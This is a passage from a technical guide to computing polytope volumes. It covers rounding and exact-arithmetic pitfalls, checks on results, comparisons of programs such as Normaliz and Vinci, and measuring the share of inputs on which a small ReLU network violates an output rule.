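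De Loera and colleagues had trouble with the same part of Vinci, which gave incorrect or even negative volumes for most polytopes in Vinci's own collection. They attributed this to a bug. They also corrected a published value of 1.56439 × 10^−6 to exactly 1/622,080, about 1.6075 × 10^−6. A negative volume is easy to spot, but nobody would notice an error of 3% by looking at the number.

Stability can also conflict with speed. When Lasserre's recursion eliminates a variable, the safest choice is the one with the largest coefficient. Vinci instead uses the first coefficient above 0.01, because the recursion can then reuse more stored face volumes. On rh-10-25, this rule took about 6 seconds and the safer one about 29, and both gave correct results.

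### How many digits the exact answer can have

Rational arithmetic removes rounding errors altogether, but the numbers can become very long. If the input is a list of vertices, there is a reasonable limit. Let L be the product of the denominators of all the vertices' coordinates. Every simplex in a triangulation then has a volume of the form

integer / (d! · L^d),

and so does their sum. *On the reverse Loomis-Whitney inequality* (2016) states the general result: the number of digits in the volume is at most polynomial in the size of the vertex description. For the pentagon, L = 3 and the area is 228/18.

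No such limit holds for the inequality description. Dyer and Frieze had asked whether one exists, and Lawrence answered with a family of counterexamples. Let u = (1/2, 1/4, …, 1/2^d) and send each point x of the unit cube to

x / (1 + u·x).

This map keeps flat faces flat, so the image is again a polytope. It has only 2d inequalities, y_i ≥ 0 and y_i + u·y ≤ 1 for each i. The map also sends the forward cones at the cube's vertices to simplices, so their volumes are finite without any cutting. The signed sum is

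2^(d(d+3)/2) / d! · Σ ±1/N,

where N runs over the integers from 2^d to 2^(d+1) − 1. The sign is plus if N has an odd number of ones in binary and minus otherwise. In the plane this gives

16 · (1/4 − 1/5 − 1/6 + 1/7) = 44/105.

The image of the square has corners (0,0), (2/3,0), (4/7,4/7) and (0,4/5), and its area is indeed 44/105.

Suppose that p is a prime between 2^d and 2^(d+1). Since 2p is outside the range, 1/p is the only term whose denominator is divisible by p. Neither the other terms nor the power of 2 in front can cancel that factor. The denominator of the volume is therefore a multiple of every prime in the range, as 105 is a multiple of 5 and 7.

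By the prime number theorem, the number of these primes grows almost as fast as 2^d. In dimension 10 there are 137, and the denominator has more than 400 digits. In dimension 20 there are 73,586, and the denominator has more than 440,000 digits, although the input is only 40 inequalities whose numerators and denominators have at most seven digits each.

These polytopes are artificial, but ordinary ones can need long numbers too. When Enge used pd to convert some of the random polytopes between descriptions, the program stopped because its integers had overflowed a limit of about 1,000 digits. Some conversions needed a setting of 2,000. A floating-point program would have rounded the numbers and continued without reporting a problem.

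### Adding billions of fractions

The intermediate sums can have very long numerators and denominators even if the final fraction is short. In 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7, the denominator of the running total grows from 2 to 6, 30 and 210. In Normaliz's signed decomposition, the point ω usually has very large coordinates, so each simplex volume has a long denominator. According to Bruns, adding the volumes one at a time can take 99% of the computing time. In extreme cases the numerators and denominators fill gigabytes and the calculation never finishes.

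The problem is that nearly every addition involves the long running total. Normaliz avoids this with what Bruns calls an addition pyramid, a row of partial sums q0, q1, q2 and so on:

1. Add each new volume to q0 until q0 contains eight of them.
2. Then add q0 to q1 and start q0 again with the next volume.
3. When q1 has received eight such sums, add it to q2 and start it again, and so on up the row.
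4. At the end, add all the partial sums together.

The number of additions stays the same, but most of them now involve short fractions. For the 6.6 million signed simplices of the five-candidate Condorcet polytope, the program adds a sum of two million or more volumes only three times, apart from the last step.

Even this is too slow for the largest polytopes, so Normaliz also has a fixed-precision mode. It still computes each simplex volume as an exact fraction, but truncates it to 100 decimal places before adding it to the total. Each of the T volumes is off by less than 10^−100, so the total is off by less than T · 10^−100. For the Condorcet polytope, the actual error was over a thousand times smaller than this bound, because the errors in positive and negative terms partly cancel. For the largest polytope, with 39 billion simplices, the bound is 4 × 10^−90.

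Floating-point arithmetic does not guarantee a fixed bound on the absolute error because it keeps a fixed number of leading digits. A term of size 10^100 would lose everything after its first 16 digits. Fixed precision keeps all 101 digits before the decimal point and another 100 after it, so large terms can cancel safely. Because this bounds only the absolute error, a volume of 10^−95 would need more decimals, which the user can request.

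For the Condorcet polytope, adding up the volumes took 13.9 seconds in fixed precision and 52.5 seconds with exact fractions. Bruns and Ichim used exact fractions for up to 609 million simplices and fixed precision for the two largest polytopes.

### Checks and what they catch

Most programs give neither an exact fraction nor an error bound. The user can still test the answer:

| Check | Catches | Can miss |
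|---|---|---|
| Repeat with another c | Cancellation, missing vertices | A lost or misread inequality |
| Translate and rescale | Cancellation, tolerances that depend on the units | A lost or misread inequality |
| Compare a triangulation with a signed method | Errors in either decomposition | Errors in shared steps, such as finding the vertices |
| Cut by a hyperplane and add the two volumes | Lost or duplicated pieces | A wrong constant factor |
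| Compare with a sampled estimate | Large errors from almost any source | Errors below about 1% |

Changing c is the check on Lawrence's formula that takes the least computation, because the vertices stay the same. If the pentagon's list lacked (0,2), c = (1,1) would give 41/3 and c = (2,1) would give 40/3. A related test needs only one c. Replacing f(v)^d by 1 in every term should make the sum zero, by identities that follow from Brion's theorem. For c = (1,1) and the list without (0,2), the sum is 1/4.

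Translating the polytope leaves its volume unchanged, and scaling it by a factor λ multiplies the volume by λ^d, so recomputing the volume after either change checks the answer. To detect rounding errors, λ should not be a power of 2, because floating-point numbers are stored in binary and doubling every coordinate changes only the exponents, which repeats the same errors. This makes a power of 2 ideal for detecting tolerances. If the program treats everything below 10^−9 as zero, for example, doubling the coordinates can change the significant binary digits of the result, and rounding cannot explain the change.

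Cutting the pentagon along x1 = 1 gives pieces of area 5/2 and 61/6, which add up to 38/3. The cut should avoid the vertices. The line x1 = 2, for example, passes through the vertex (2,4), so cutting there would make the descriptions of both pieces degenerate and the check would test something else. The check works best when the cut forces the program to decompose the pieces differently from the whole.

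Sampling is the most independent check, because it only tests whether points satisfy the original inequalities and doesn't use vertices, determinants or faces. The sample sizes in *Practical volume computation of structured convex bodies* amount to about 40,000 hits (points that land inside the polytope) for an error of at most 1% with about 95% probability, and about 400 hits for 10%. If the polytope fills a millionth of the sampled region, getting 40,000 hits requires about 40 billion points. Sampling would still have exposed Vinci's 9.287 × 10^−8 as wrong after a single point, because that value implies that the polytope fills more than the whole simplex.

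If several polytopes divide a region of known volume, their volumes must add up to that volume. The same check works for the regions of a ReLU network inside an input box. Bruns and Ichim used it on elections with five candidates. Leaving aside ties, the pairwise majorities form one of 12 patterns, up to renaming the candidates, and the 12 probabilities add up to 1. They call this an excellent test of the algorithm.

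The test is slightly weaker than it looks, because they did not compute all 12 probabilities separately. In six of the patterns, some candidate beats all the others or loses to all of them. Bruns and Ichim derived these six from four volumes and a symmetry. Working through the subtractions, the sum of the six is

2 · P(winner) − P(winner and loser).

Here "winner" means that some candidate beats all the others, and "loser" that some candidate loses to all the others. The probability that the majorities rank all five candidates in a consistent order, which was one of the hardest to compute, no longer appears in the sum. An error in it would affect the total only if the same error also entered the calculation of the other six patterns. Checking which volumes can change a sum like this is useful before relying on it.

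### When a floating-point volume can support a proof

Passing all these checks makes a volume credible but proves nothing about it. A proof needs a guaranteed error bound, and how tight that bound must be depends on the claim.

Inequalities are the easiest claims to prove from approximate volumes. Among five-candidate elections in which one candidate beats each of the others head-to-head, plurality voting elects that candidate in 61.4% of cases and the Borda rule, which awards points by rank, in 85.4%. Bruns and Ichim calculated both figures in fixed precision, with at least 14 correct decimals. Assuming that the program is correct, this proves that the Borda rule does better under their assumptions. A double-precision result without an error bound would not prove it, however large the gap looked. Printing many digits does not provide such a bound, and Vinci's volume for the 4-rules polytope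 was also printed with 13.

Floating-point output can also lead to a proof if the final check uses exact arithmetic. Suppose a program outputs the triangle (0,0), (5,0), (7/3,4) as part of a triangulation of the pentagon. A few exact calculations can confirm that its three vertices satisfy the pentagon's five inequalities, which proves that the pentagon's area is at least 10 even if the rest of the triangulation is wrong. An enclosing simplex gives an upper bound in the same way.

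Algorithms often only need to know which of two volumes is larger. The algorithm in *Faster Approximate Fixed Points of ℓ∞-Contractions* (Feodorov and Haslebacher, 2026) repeatedly compares volumes to find a point that a given function almost leaves in place. Feodorov and Haslebacher note that an exact volume may need a number of bits that is exponential in d. This does little harm in their algorithm because the long numbers are used only for comparisons and never enter later steps. They suggest that suitable rounding might avoid the long numbers. Rounding does not change which volume is larger if the two volumes differ by more than the sum of their error bounds.

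An error bound alone, however small, cannot prove that the two volumes are equal. One also needs to know something about their denominators. The pentagon's area is an integer divided by 18, so a computed area of 12.65 with a guaranteed error below 0.02 is enough to determine it exactly. Multiplying by 18 gives 227.7 with an error below 0.36, so the integer must be 228 and the area is 38/3. For any polytope whose vertices are integer points, d! times the volume is an integer, so computing that product with a guaranteed error below 1/2 determines the volume exactly. When a polytope is described only by inequalities, Lawrence's examples show that the required precision can be impractically high.

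A computed volume is also a poor way to prove that a polytope has no interior. A floating-point result of zero may be an underflow or a failure like HOT's, and a result of 10^−20 may be rounding error. The flatness test from the preparation step determines whether the polytope has an interior by solving one linear program in exact arithmetic.

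## Choosing a method and a program, and how far each gets

Most failed volume calculations end without an answer because the program runs out of time or memory. Whether this happens depends mainly on how many facets and vertices the polytope has, and these numbers are also the best guide to choosing a method.

### A rule based on facets and vertices

Bruns gives a rule of thumb for the three main algorithms in Normaliz:

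- Triangulate if the polytope has few vertices, even if it has many facets.
- Use signed decomposition if it has very few facets and many vertices.
- Use descent through the faces if the two numbers are similar.

Triangulation builds its simplices from the vertices, signed decomposition builds them from the inequalities, and descent uses both. The times below come from one server, with 20 threads for triangulation and descent and 32 for signed decomposition.

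| Polytope | Dimension | Facets | Vertices | Triangulation | Descent | Signed decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cyclo60 | 16 | 656,100 | 60 | 40 s | 3 h 14 min | not timed |
| A443 | 29 | 4,948 | 48 | 1.6 s | 18 s | not timed |
| bool mod S5 | 26 | 235 | 120 | 1 h 10 min | 2 min 28 s | not timed |
| Strict Borda | 23 | 33 | 6,363 | 5 h 30 min | 25 s | 1.7 s |
| 24-dimensional cube | 24 | 48 | 16.8 million | too large | 12 h | 2 min 13 s |

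The rule holds in every row, and a bad choice can make the computation take thousands of times longer. Bruns and Ichim had not expected descent to do so well on bool mod S5, a polytope from statistical ranking, because it has few enough vertices that triangulation seemed the natural choice.

Choosing a method is difficult because users often know only one of the two numbers at the start. Normaliz tests whether the polytope suits signed decomposition, then descent, then a method called symmetrization, and triangulates if none of them fits. It often has to choose with partial information, so Bruns suggests that users should sometimes select or exclude an algorithm themselves.

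### Shortcuts worth trying first

If the variables split into two groups and no inequality involves variables from both, the polytope is a product of two lower-dimensional polytopes. Its volume is the product of their volumes, so there is no need to triangulate or decompose the whole polytope.

*On the volumes of the elliptope, metric polytope, and cut polytope* uses this for cut polytopes. A cut splits the points of a graph into two groups and marks each edge with 1 if it joins the groups and 0 if it does not. The cut polytope is the convex hull of all the resulting vectors. For a cycle with n edges, it is the unit cube with 2^(n−1) corners cut off, each of volume 1/n!, so its volume is 1 − 2^(n−1)/n!. For a triangle, this is 1/3. For two triangles that share a single point, the cut polytope is the product of the triangles' cut polytopes, so its volume is 1/9.

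Normaliz also recognizes parallelotopes, the images of cubes under linear maps. It computes the volume of one corner simplex and multiplies by d!, which takes about 0.01 seconds even in dimension 28. All the cube timings in this section come from runs that bypassed this shortcut, so they measure the general algorithms.

Symmetrization helps when several variables play the same role. Take six non-negative shares that add up to 1, and suppose we want the fraction of cases in which

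x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2(x4 + x5 + x6).

The first three shares have the same coefficient everywhere, and so do the last three. We can therefore replace them by their sums, y and 1 − y, and the condition becomes y ≥ 2/3. The price is that different values of y are no longer equally likely. Three shares with sum y fill a triangle whose area is proportional to y², so each y has weight y²(1−y)². The answer is

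∫ from 2/3 to 1 of 30y²(1−y)² dy = 17/81.

Symmetrization has reduced a five-dimensional volume to a one-dimensional integral. On the 55-dimensional polytope 8x8-score, it took 6 minutes, while descent took 4 hours 38 minutes. Normaliz tries symmetrization only if the input is a list of constraints that includes xi ≥ 0 for every variable.

### Five programs

| Program | Input for a volume | Arithmetic | Methods | Parallel | Version |
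|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinci | vertices, inequalities or both | double precision | Cohen and Hickey, HOT, Lasserre, Lawrence | no | 1.0.5 (2003) |
| Qhull | vertices | double precision | interior point and boundary, Delaunay | no | 2019.1 (as of 2020) |
| lrs | vertices | exact | triangulation by reverse search | yes, as mplrs | 7.4 |
| LattE integrale | inequalities | exact | triangulation, cone decomposition | no | 1.7.2 (2014) |
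| Normaliz | either | exact or fixed precision | triangulation, descent, signed decomposition, symmetrization | yes | 3.10.5 (2025) |

The developers of lrs and Normaliz still update them regularly. openSUSE's *Compare commits* shows the Linux distribution updating Normaliz from 3.10.4 to 3.10.5. In *lrslib*, Avis describes how lrs starts with 64-bit integers, moves to 128 bits if a number overflows, and then switches to GMP, a library for integers of any length. Problems that fit into 64 bits typically run three to four times as fast as with GMP, and those that fit into 128 bits run twice as fast.

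According to Avis, version 7.4 makes an exception for volumes and computes them in GMP, so the volume itself cannot cause an overflow. Users of Debian and Ubuntu may have to download this version themselves, because the lrslib home page lists their packaged version as 7.1. The program does not keep its output in memory, so it is a good choice when the vertices are known and memory is limited.

Vinci has not had a release since July 2003, but ManKier's *Package vinci* still lists version 1.0.5 among current Linux packages. Its age alone causes few problems. When Enge compiled the 1997 source code on a modern laptop, it needed only a few small patches.

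Vinci uses only one processor core and relies on other programs to find missing vertices or inequalities. It also returns zero for a flat polytope, which is correct but unhelpful for an election polytope, which is flat because its 24 shares add up to 1. Bruns and Ichim avoid the zero result by adding the origin as an extra vertex, which turns the polytope into a 24-dimensional pyramid. Dividing this pyramid's volume by 1/24!, the volume of the pyramid over the simplex of all election results, gives the probability.

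For most new projects, Normaliz is the best program to start with. It accepts either description, returns a fraction and covers all three cases of Bruns's rule. Qhull is convenient for approximate volumes in low dimensions, and LattE for a second exact calculation by a different method. Vinci can be very fast and is a useful cross-check if you check its floating-point answer as described in the previous section.

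### The 1997 comparison and its repetition

Büeler, Enge and Fukuda tested seven methods on 20 polytopes in 1997, and Enge repeated the tests in 2020. Each cell below gives the 1997 time and then the 2020 time, in seconds, excluding conversion between descriptions. The column for Lawrence's formula gives times for the version for simple polytopes.

| Polytope | Facets | Vertices | Boundary triangulation | Cohen and Hickey | HOT | Revised Lasserre | Lawrence |
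|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-dimensional cube | 28 | 16,384 | – | – | 3,300; 35 | 10; 0.093 | 13; 0.15 |
| rh-10-25 | 25 | 7,724 | – | 34,000; 590 | 390; 6.7 | 600; 5.7 | 15; 0.15 |
| CC8(11) | 88 | 121 | 3,500; 27 | 65; 0.88 | 17; 0.22 | 4,400; 31 | – |
| Fm-6 | 59 | 177 | 1,100,000; 7,800 | 25; 0.32 | 12; 0.15 | 6,900; 83 | – |
| rv-8-30 | 4,482 | 30 | 170; 1.6 | 6.9; 0.037 | 6.8; 0.034 | – | – |
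| 9-dimensional cross polytope | 512 | 18 | 0.9; 0.010 | 0.3; 0.0011 | 0.3; 0.0011 | 2,700; 16 | – |

A dash means that the method was impractical for that polytope or did not apply to it. The signed methods and Lasserre's recursion are fastest at the top of the table, where the polytopes have few facets, and triangulation does well at the bottom, where they have few vertices. Choosing the wrong method wastes the most time on Fm-6, where boundary triangulation took nearly 13 days and HOT took 12 seconds.

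HOT was the only method that finished all 20 polytopes, so it is a sensible default for Vinci. It was rarely much slower than the fastest method on polytopes with few vertices, but on the 14-dimensional cube it took 330 times as long as revised Lasserre. CC8(11) is a product of two four-dimensional cyclic polytopes, so its volume could have been found with two small calculations, but by design the benchmark does not use that structure.

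The computations ran 37 to 450 times as fast in 2020 as in 1997. Both extremes come from converting vertices to inequalities, and the range for the volume methods alone is 52 to 200. Enge concludes that the ranking of the methods has not changed. A small exception is rv-8-30, where Delaunay triangulation was the fastest in 1997, at 4.0 seconds, but was slower than both HOT and Cohen and Hickey's method in 2020.

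A computer 100 times as fast can handle only a few more dimensions in the same time. In the 1997 tests on cubes, Cohen and Hickey's method took 11 times as long in dimension 10 as in dimension 9. Between dimensions 10 and 14, the time for HOT grew by a factor of about 3.7 per dimension, and the time for revised Lasserre by about 2.1. At those rates, the faster computer would add about two dimensions with Cohen and Hickey's method, three or four with HOT and six with revised Lasserre, if it had enough memory.

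Enge also compares the gain with Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip should have grown about 2,000-fold in 22 years. Much of that growth went into additional cores, which a serial program like Vinci cannot use. Different cores could work on different faces, but the faster methods save time by storing the volume of a face and reusing it elsewhere, so the cores would have to exchange results constantly.

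### Vinci against Normaliz

Normaliz uses many cores, but Bruns and Ichim also ran its descent algorithm on a single thread to compare it with Vinci. The Normaliz times include finding the vertices or inequalities. For Vinci, another program did this, and that program's time is in a separate column.

| Polytope | Normaliz, descent | Conversion for Vinci | Revised Lasserre | HOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
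| Strict Borda | 4 min 33 s | 2.4 s | 1 min 25 s | 1 min 18 s |
| 4 rules | 85 h 39 min | 9 min 49 s | out of memory | 7 h 54 min |
| 8x8-score | 95 h 9 min | 9 min 54 s | error | over 250 h |
| lo-6 | 40 min | 2 min 33 s | too many facets | 5 min 15 s |
| 20-dimensional cube | 43 min | 3 h 21 min | 33 s | out of memory |
| 20-dimensional cross polytope | 18 s | 2 h 15 min | too many facets | 1 h 23 min |

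When HOT finishes, it is often several times as fast as Normaliz's descent, partly because floating-point arithmetic is fast. However, HOT needs far more memory and runs on a single thread. With 20 threads, Normaliz finished 4 rules in 4 hours 51 minutes, sooner than HOT.

Adding threads gives diminishing returns. On the polytope for another voting paradox, parallel efficiency was 84% with eight threads and 53% with 32, so 32 threads were only about 17 times as fast as one.

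A better algorithm saved more time than extra cores did. On one thread, Normaliz took 50 hours to compute Strict Borda by triangulation and less than five minutes by descent.

### Why dimension 119 was possible

Tests by Bruns and Ichim computed exact volumes in dimensions up to 55, and signed decomposition has since reached dimension 119. Before those tests, Emiris and Fisikopoulos, who study sampling methods, wrote in 2018 that several exact programs, including Normaliz, "cannot handle general polytopes for dimension d>15". Bruns and Ichim replied that their experience did not fully support this.

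The number of inequalities explains these results much better than the dimension does. Signed decomposition triangulates the boundary of the polar polytope, which has one vertex for each inequality. Stanley extended McMullen's upper bound theorem to triangulated boundaries, so the formula for the largest possible number of vertices, given in the section on preparing the input, also limits the number of signed simplices. In dimension 119 with m inequalities, it reduces to

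2 · C(m − 60, m − 119).

The table compares this limit with the five-candidate election polytopes. The times cover everything before the summation of the volumes.

| Inequalities | Upper bound | Signed simplices | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 | 15 million | 6.6 million | 18 s | 1.7 GB |
| 125 | 165 million | 94 million | 12 min 40 s | 26 GB |
| 126 | 1.6 billion | 609 million | 50 min | 56 GB |
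| 127 | 13 billion | 5.5 billion | 13 h 30 min | 113 GB |
| 128 | 99 billion | 39 billion | 125 h 27 min | 646 GB |

These polytopes have between 39% and 57% of the largest possible number of signed simplices, so they are not especially easy for their size. The calculation is feasible because m is barely larger than d. If m − d stays at 5, the maximum grows roughly like the fifth power of the dimension. Raising m increases it far more, and a polytope with 238 inequalities in dimension 119, as many as a cube has, could need around 10^48 signed simplices.

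The same formula shows that a limit at dimension 15 would exclude some polytopes that are feasible and include others that may be infeasible. Every 20-dimensional polytope with 40 inequalities has a signed decomposition into at most 40 million simplices, which is few enough to compute easily. A 10-dimensional polytope with 1,000 inequalities could need 8 trillion, about 200 times as many as the largest election polytope.

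The bound takes seconds to compute, so it is worth checking before a long run. If it is below about a billion, signed decomposition should finish within a day or so on a large server, judging by the timings above. The calculation may still be easy when the bound is much higher. For the 28-dimensional cube, the bound is 70 billion, but the decomposition needs only 268 million signed simplices, and Normaliz finished in about an hour.

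Exact methods can even be faster than sampling in these dimensions. Bruns and Ichim note that Emiris and Fisikopoulos reported a much longer sampling time for the 18-dimensional cross polytope than Normaliz needed for the 20-dimensional one.

### Where general programs stop

The largest exact volumes from general programs show how little the dimension alone determines:

| Family | Largest case | Dimension | Facets or inequalities | Obstacle to the next case |
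|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-candidate elections | 128 inequalities | 119 | 128 | memory |
| Birkhoff polytopes | n = 8 | 49 | 64 | size of the polar's triangulation |
| Metric polytopes | n = 7 | 21 | 140 | 224 inequalities in dimension 28 |
| Linear ordering polytopes | n = 7 | 21 | 87,472 | more than 800 million facets |

Computing the volume of the Birkhoff polytope for n = 8 took 18 hours and 216 GB of memory. About 13 of those hours were spent extracting the boundary from the triangulation of the polar, and less than three computing volumes. For n = 9, 81 inequalities define the polytope in dimension 64, and the upper bound on the number of signed simplices rises from 50 billion to 11 trillion.

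Exact computation stops much earlier for metric polytopes. A point of the metric polytope assigns a distance to each pair of n objects, subject to four triangle inequalities for every three objects. The polytope therefore has n(n−1)/2 dimensions, and the number of inequalities grows like n³. *On the volumes of the elliptope, metric polytope, and cut polytope* reports exact volumes up to n = 7, computed with lrs 7.3 and Normaliz, and only sampled estimates from n = 8 to n = 25.

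Sampling estimates are close to the exact volumes where both have been computed. For n = 7, the average of 20 runs of the sampling program Volesti was within 1% of the exact volume for the metric polytope and within 3% for the cut polytope. The estimates can be much worse in higher dimensions. For n = 20, where the dimension is 190, the 20 estimates range from 4.9 × 10^−77 to 1.3 × 10^−73, and the averages for n = 20 and n = 21 together violate an inequality that the paper proves for the true volumes.

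The paper shows that −log(volume)/dimension never decreases as n grows, so the last exact value, for n = 7, gives a proven lower bound of 0.7027 on this quantity for every larger n.

A small change to the inequalities can make the problem easy. If we keep only the triangle inequalities that involve one chosen object, we get the rooted metric polytope. Ko, Lee and Steingrímsson proved that its volume for n + 1 objects is 2^n · n!/(2n)!. For seven objects the volume is 1/10,395, and the formula works just as well for 700 objects.

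### When a special formula wins

A recent example of such a formula comes from Erickson and Jones (2026), in *A Lattice Path Model for the Volume of the Monge Polytope*. A matrix M is a Monge matrix if

M_ij + M_IJ ≤ M_iJ + M_Ij

whenever i < I and j < J. If the entries are the costs of shipping goods from suppliers to customers, this condition guarantees that a simple greedy rule finds the cheapest plan. The Monge polytope consists of the p × q Monge matrices with non-negative entries that add up to 1. The fraction of the simplex that it fills is the probability that a random cost table has the Monge property.

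For 2 × 2 matrices, the only Monge inequality holds on half the simplex, by symmetry. For 3 × 3 matrices, the fraction of the simplex that satisfies all the Monge inequalities is 17/1296, about 1.3%. For 6 × 6 matrices it is about 6 × 10^−21, so estimating it by sampling random points from the simplex would be impractical.

Erickson and Jones express the fraction as a sum over paths that cross the matrix from the top left corner to the bottom right. A path may step down, right or diagonally, but it may not step right, then down one or more times, then right again. The 3 × 3 case has ten such paths. Their terms add up to 51/16, and dividing by 243 gives 17/1296.

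Their program sweeps across the matrix once, keeping a running total for each state a path can be in at a given entry, instead of listing the paths one by one. This lets it compute the volume for 20 × 20 matrices, in dimension 399, in a fraction of a second.

To check the formula, Erickson and Jones triangulated small cases in Sage, but their laptops could not handle matrices larger than 6 × 6, where the polytope has dimension 35. They did not try signed decomposition, so this is weak evidence about the limits of general programs. The inequalities for neighbouring rows and columns imply all the others, so the 6 × 6 polytope has at most 61 facets, and Normaliz might well handle larger cases. For 20 × 20 matrices, the same count gives up to 761 inequalities in dimension 399, which is far beyond any general program.

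Special methods are not always this fast. Beck and Pixton computed the volume of the Birkhoff polytope for n = 10, which has dimension 81, with a method based on residues from complex analysis. The calculation took nearly 17 years of computing time, scaled to a 1 GHz processor. De Loera, Liu and Yoshida later found a formula for all Birkhoff polytopes, but the number of terms grows so quickly with n that, as Erickson and Jones point out, the formula does no better than other methods for large n.

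## Summing the volumes of a small ReLU network's regions

To measure how often a ReLU network breaks a rule, we add up the volumes of the parts of its linear regions where it does. The difficulty is usually the number of these polytopes rather than the size of any one of them.

### From a network to a list of polytopes

The calculation has seven steps:

1. Fix a box of permitted inputs, with a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate.
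2. List the on/off patterns of the neurons that occur inside the box.
3. Write down the inequalities of each pattern's region, including those of the box.
4. Add the condition that the output breaks the rule.
5. Discard empty and flat pieces, and remove redundant inequalities from the rest.
6. Compute the volume of each remaining piece.
7. Add up the volumes and divide by the volume of the box.

In the first hidden layer, a neuron with weights w and bias b is on when w·x + b is positive. A pattern therefore includes the inequality −w·x ≤ b if the neuron is on, or w·x ≤ −b if it is off.

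Later layers work the same way once the pattern of the earlier ones is fixed. Suppose the values entering one layer's ReLUs are Mx + m, and let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. If the next layer has weight matrix W and bias vector b, the values entering its ReLUs are

W D (Mx + m) + b,

which is again an affine function of x. The same formula gives the network's output, so a condition such as "the output is at least 1/4" adds one more linear inequality.

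One of the two common ways to list the patterns, used in *DISCO Verification* (Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues, 2021), is to start from the box and go through the neurons one at a time. For each neuron, linear programs determine whether it can be on and whether it can be off, given the inequalities collected so far. If both are possible, the search splits into two branches, which can run in parallel.

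Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, instead walk from region to region. They start at an input in the box, flip the state of one neuron at a time and check whether the new pattern's inequalities have a solution in the box. They treat each layer separately because flipping a neuron changes the inequalities of all later layers. They prove that the walk reaches every region that meets the box.

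A walk should keep flat pieces until it has finished. If two neurons switch on the same hyperplane, crossing it changes both states, and a pattern with only one of them changed can hold only on the hyperplane itself. A walk that discards such patterns may never reach the other side. The neuron-by-neuron search can safely discard a flat piece immediately, because adding inequalities cannot enlarge it.

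### A network with two neurons

Take the network

y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

on the unit square, with the rule that y must stay below 1/4. The neurons switch on the lines x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 = x2, which are the square's diagonals. All four patterns occur, and each region is a triangle of area 1/4 with a corner at (1/2,1/2).

| First neuron | Second neuron | Region's other corners | y | Part that breaks the rule | Its area |
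|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | (0,1), (1,1) | x1 + x2 − 1 | x1 + x2 ≥ 5/4 | 9/64 |
| on | on | (1,0), (1,1) | 2x2 − 1 | x2 ≥ 5/8 | 9/128 |
| off | on | (0,0), (1,0) | x2 − x1 | none | 0 |
| off | off | (0,0), (0,1) | 0 | none | 0 |

For the pattern with both neurons on, the full list of inequalities is

x1 + x2 ≥ 1, x1 ≥ x2, 2x2 − 1 ≥ 1/4, 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1.

Only x1 ≥ x2, x2 ≥ 5/8 and x1 ≤ 1 are necessary. They define a triangle with corners (5/8,5/8), (1,5/8) and (1,1), whose area is 1/2 · 3/8 · 3/8 = 9/128. Keeping the redundant inequality x2 ≤ 1 would make the vertex (1,1) degenerate.

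With the second neuron off, the violating triangle has corners (1/4,1), (1,1) and (5/8,5/8). Its base is 3/4 and its height is 3/8, so its area is 9/64. The two triangles have a total area of 27/128. The square has area 1, so the network breaks the rule on 27/128 of its inputs, or about 21%.

### When it is safe to add the volumes

Adding the areas is correct only if the pieces don't overlap, and regions of the same network don't. In the first layer where two patterns differ, the neurons receive the same affine functions under both patterns, because all earlier layers agree. For some neuron in that layer, the function must be at least zero under one pattern and at most zero under the other, so it is exactly zero at any point in both regions. These points lie in a hyperplane, which has volume zero.

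The exception is a function that is zero everywhere. Suppose we pass the output y of the example through another ReLU. Both of the original neurons are off in the left-hand triangle, so the new neuron receives 0 throughout it. The inequalities "at least zero" and "at most zero" both hold on the whole triangle, so a program that uses them lists the triangle twice and gets a total area of 5/4 for the square. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) defines regions with strict inequalities on both sides, which would exclude the triangle and give 3/4. Treating a neuron as off when it receives zero solves the problem.

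This almost never happens with randomly chosen weights, but it can happen in networks without bias terms. If every neuron in one layer of such a network is off, all the neurons in the next layer receive exactly zero.

Adding results from different calculations needs more care because their regions may overlap. Suppose one person tests the example network for x1 ≤ 3/4 and finds a violating area of 15/128, while another tests it for x1 ≥ 1/4 and finds 27/128. The sum, 42/128 or about 33% of the square, counts the violating area between x1 = 1/4 and x1 = 3/4 twice.

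Classification rules can cause the same mistake within a single region. If the correct class is 1, the inputs where class 2 scores higher than class 1 may overlap those where class 3 does. Dividing the region by the highest-scoring class is safer. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) does this by adding, for each class, the inequalities that make that class's score higher than every other score, so the resulting pieces can't overlap.

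### Checking the total against the box

The four regions of the example have area 1/4 each and add up to 1, as they should. This would expose a missing or repeated region, but it does not test the violating triangles, whose areas are not part of the sum. A better check also computes the part of each region that obeys the rule:

9/64 + 7/64 + 9/128 + 23/128 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.

If the volumes are computed with exact fractions, this check can prove that the list is complete. When the pieces lie inside the box, don't overlap and have a total volume equal to the box's, anything missing has volume zero. This holds even if the program that found the patterns used floating-point arithmetic.

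This is useful because such searches seem to miss regions. A layer of 16 neurons with three inputs and non-degenerate weights divides the input space into exactly 697 regions. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) reports an average of 696.80 over five trained networks, which suggests that one search found only 696. For five inputs, the average was 6,884.87 instead of 6,885. The searches used a floating-point solver for the linear programs, so rounding or tolerances are the most likely cause.

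An incomplete list of regions still gives guaranteed bounds on the violating share. If the search had missed the right-hand region of the example, the pieces found would have a violating area of 9/64 and a safe area of 39/64. The true violating share would then be between 9/64 and 25/64 (14% to 39%). These bounds can become tight long before the search finishes if a few regions fill most of the box. Girard-Satabin and colleagues sampled 10,000 random inputs for several small networks and found that, in some of them, a very small number of regions contained almost 70% of the inputs.

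The check can't detect an error in the network's description. If a program read the bias −1 in the example as −1/2, the four regions would still fill the square, but the violating share would be 71/128, more than twice the correct value. Running the original network at one interior point of each region and comparing its pattern and output with the program's would catch this.

### Exact weights

Rational arithmetic needs rational weights, and every finite floating-point number is already a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. Python's *Floating-Point Arithmetic* gives the example of 0.1, which the computer stores as

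3602879701896397 / 2^55.

The method `as_integer_ratio` returns this fraction exactly. Copying the printed decimal into a program that calculates with fractions changes the weight slightly, because the program would read 0.1 as 1/10.

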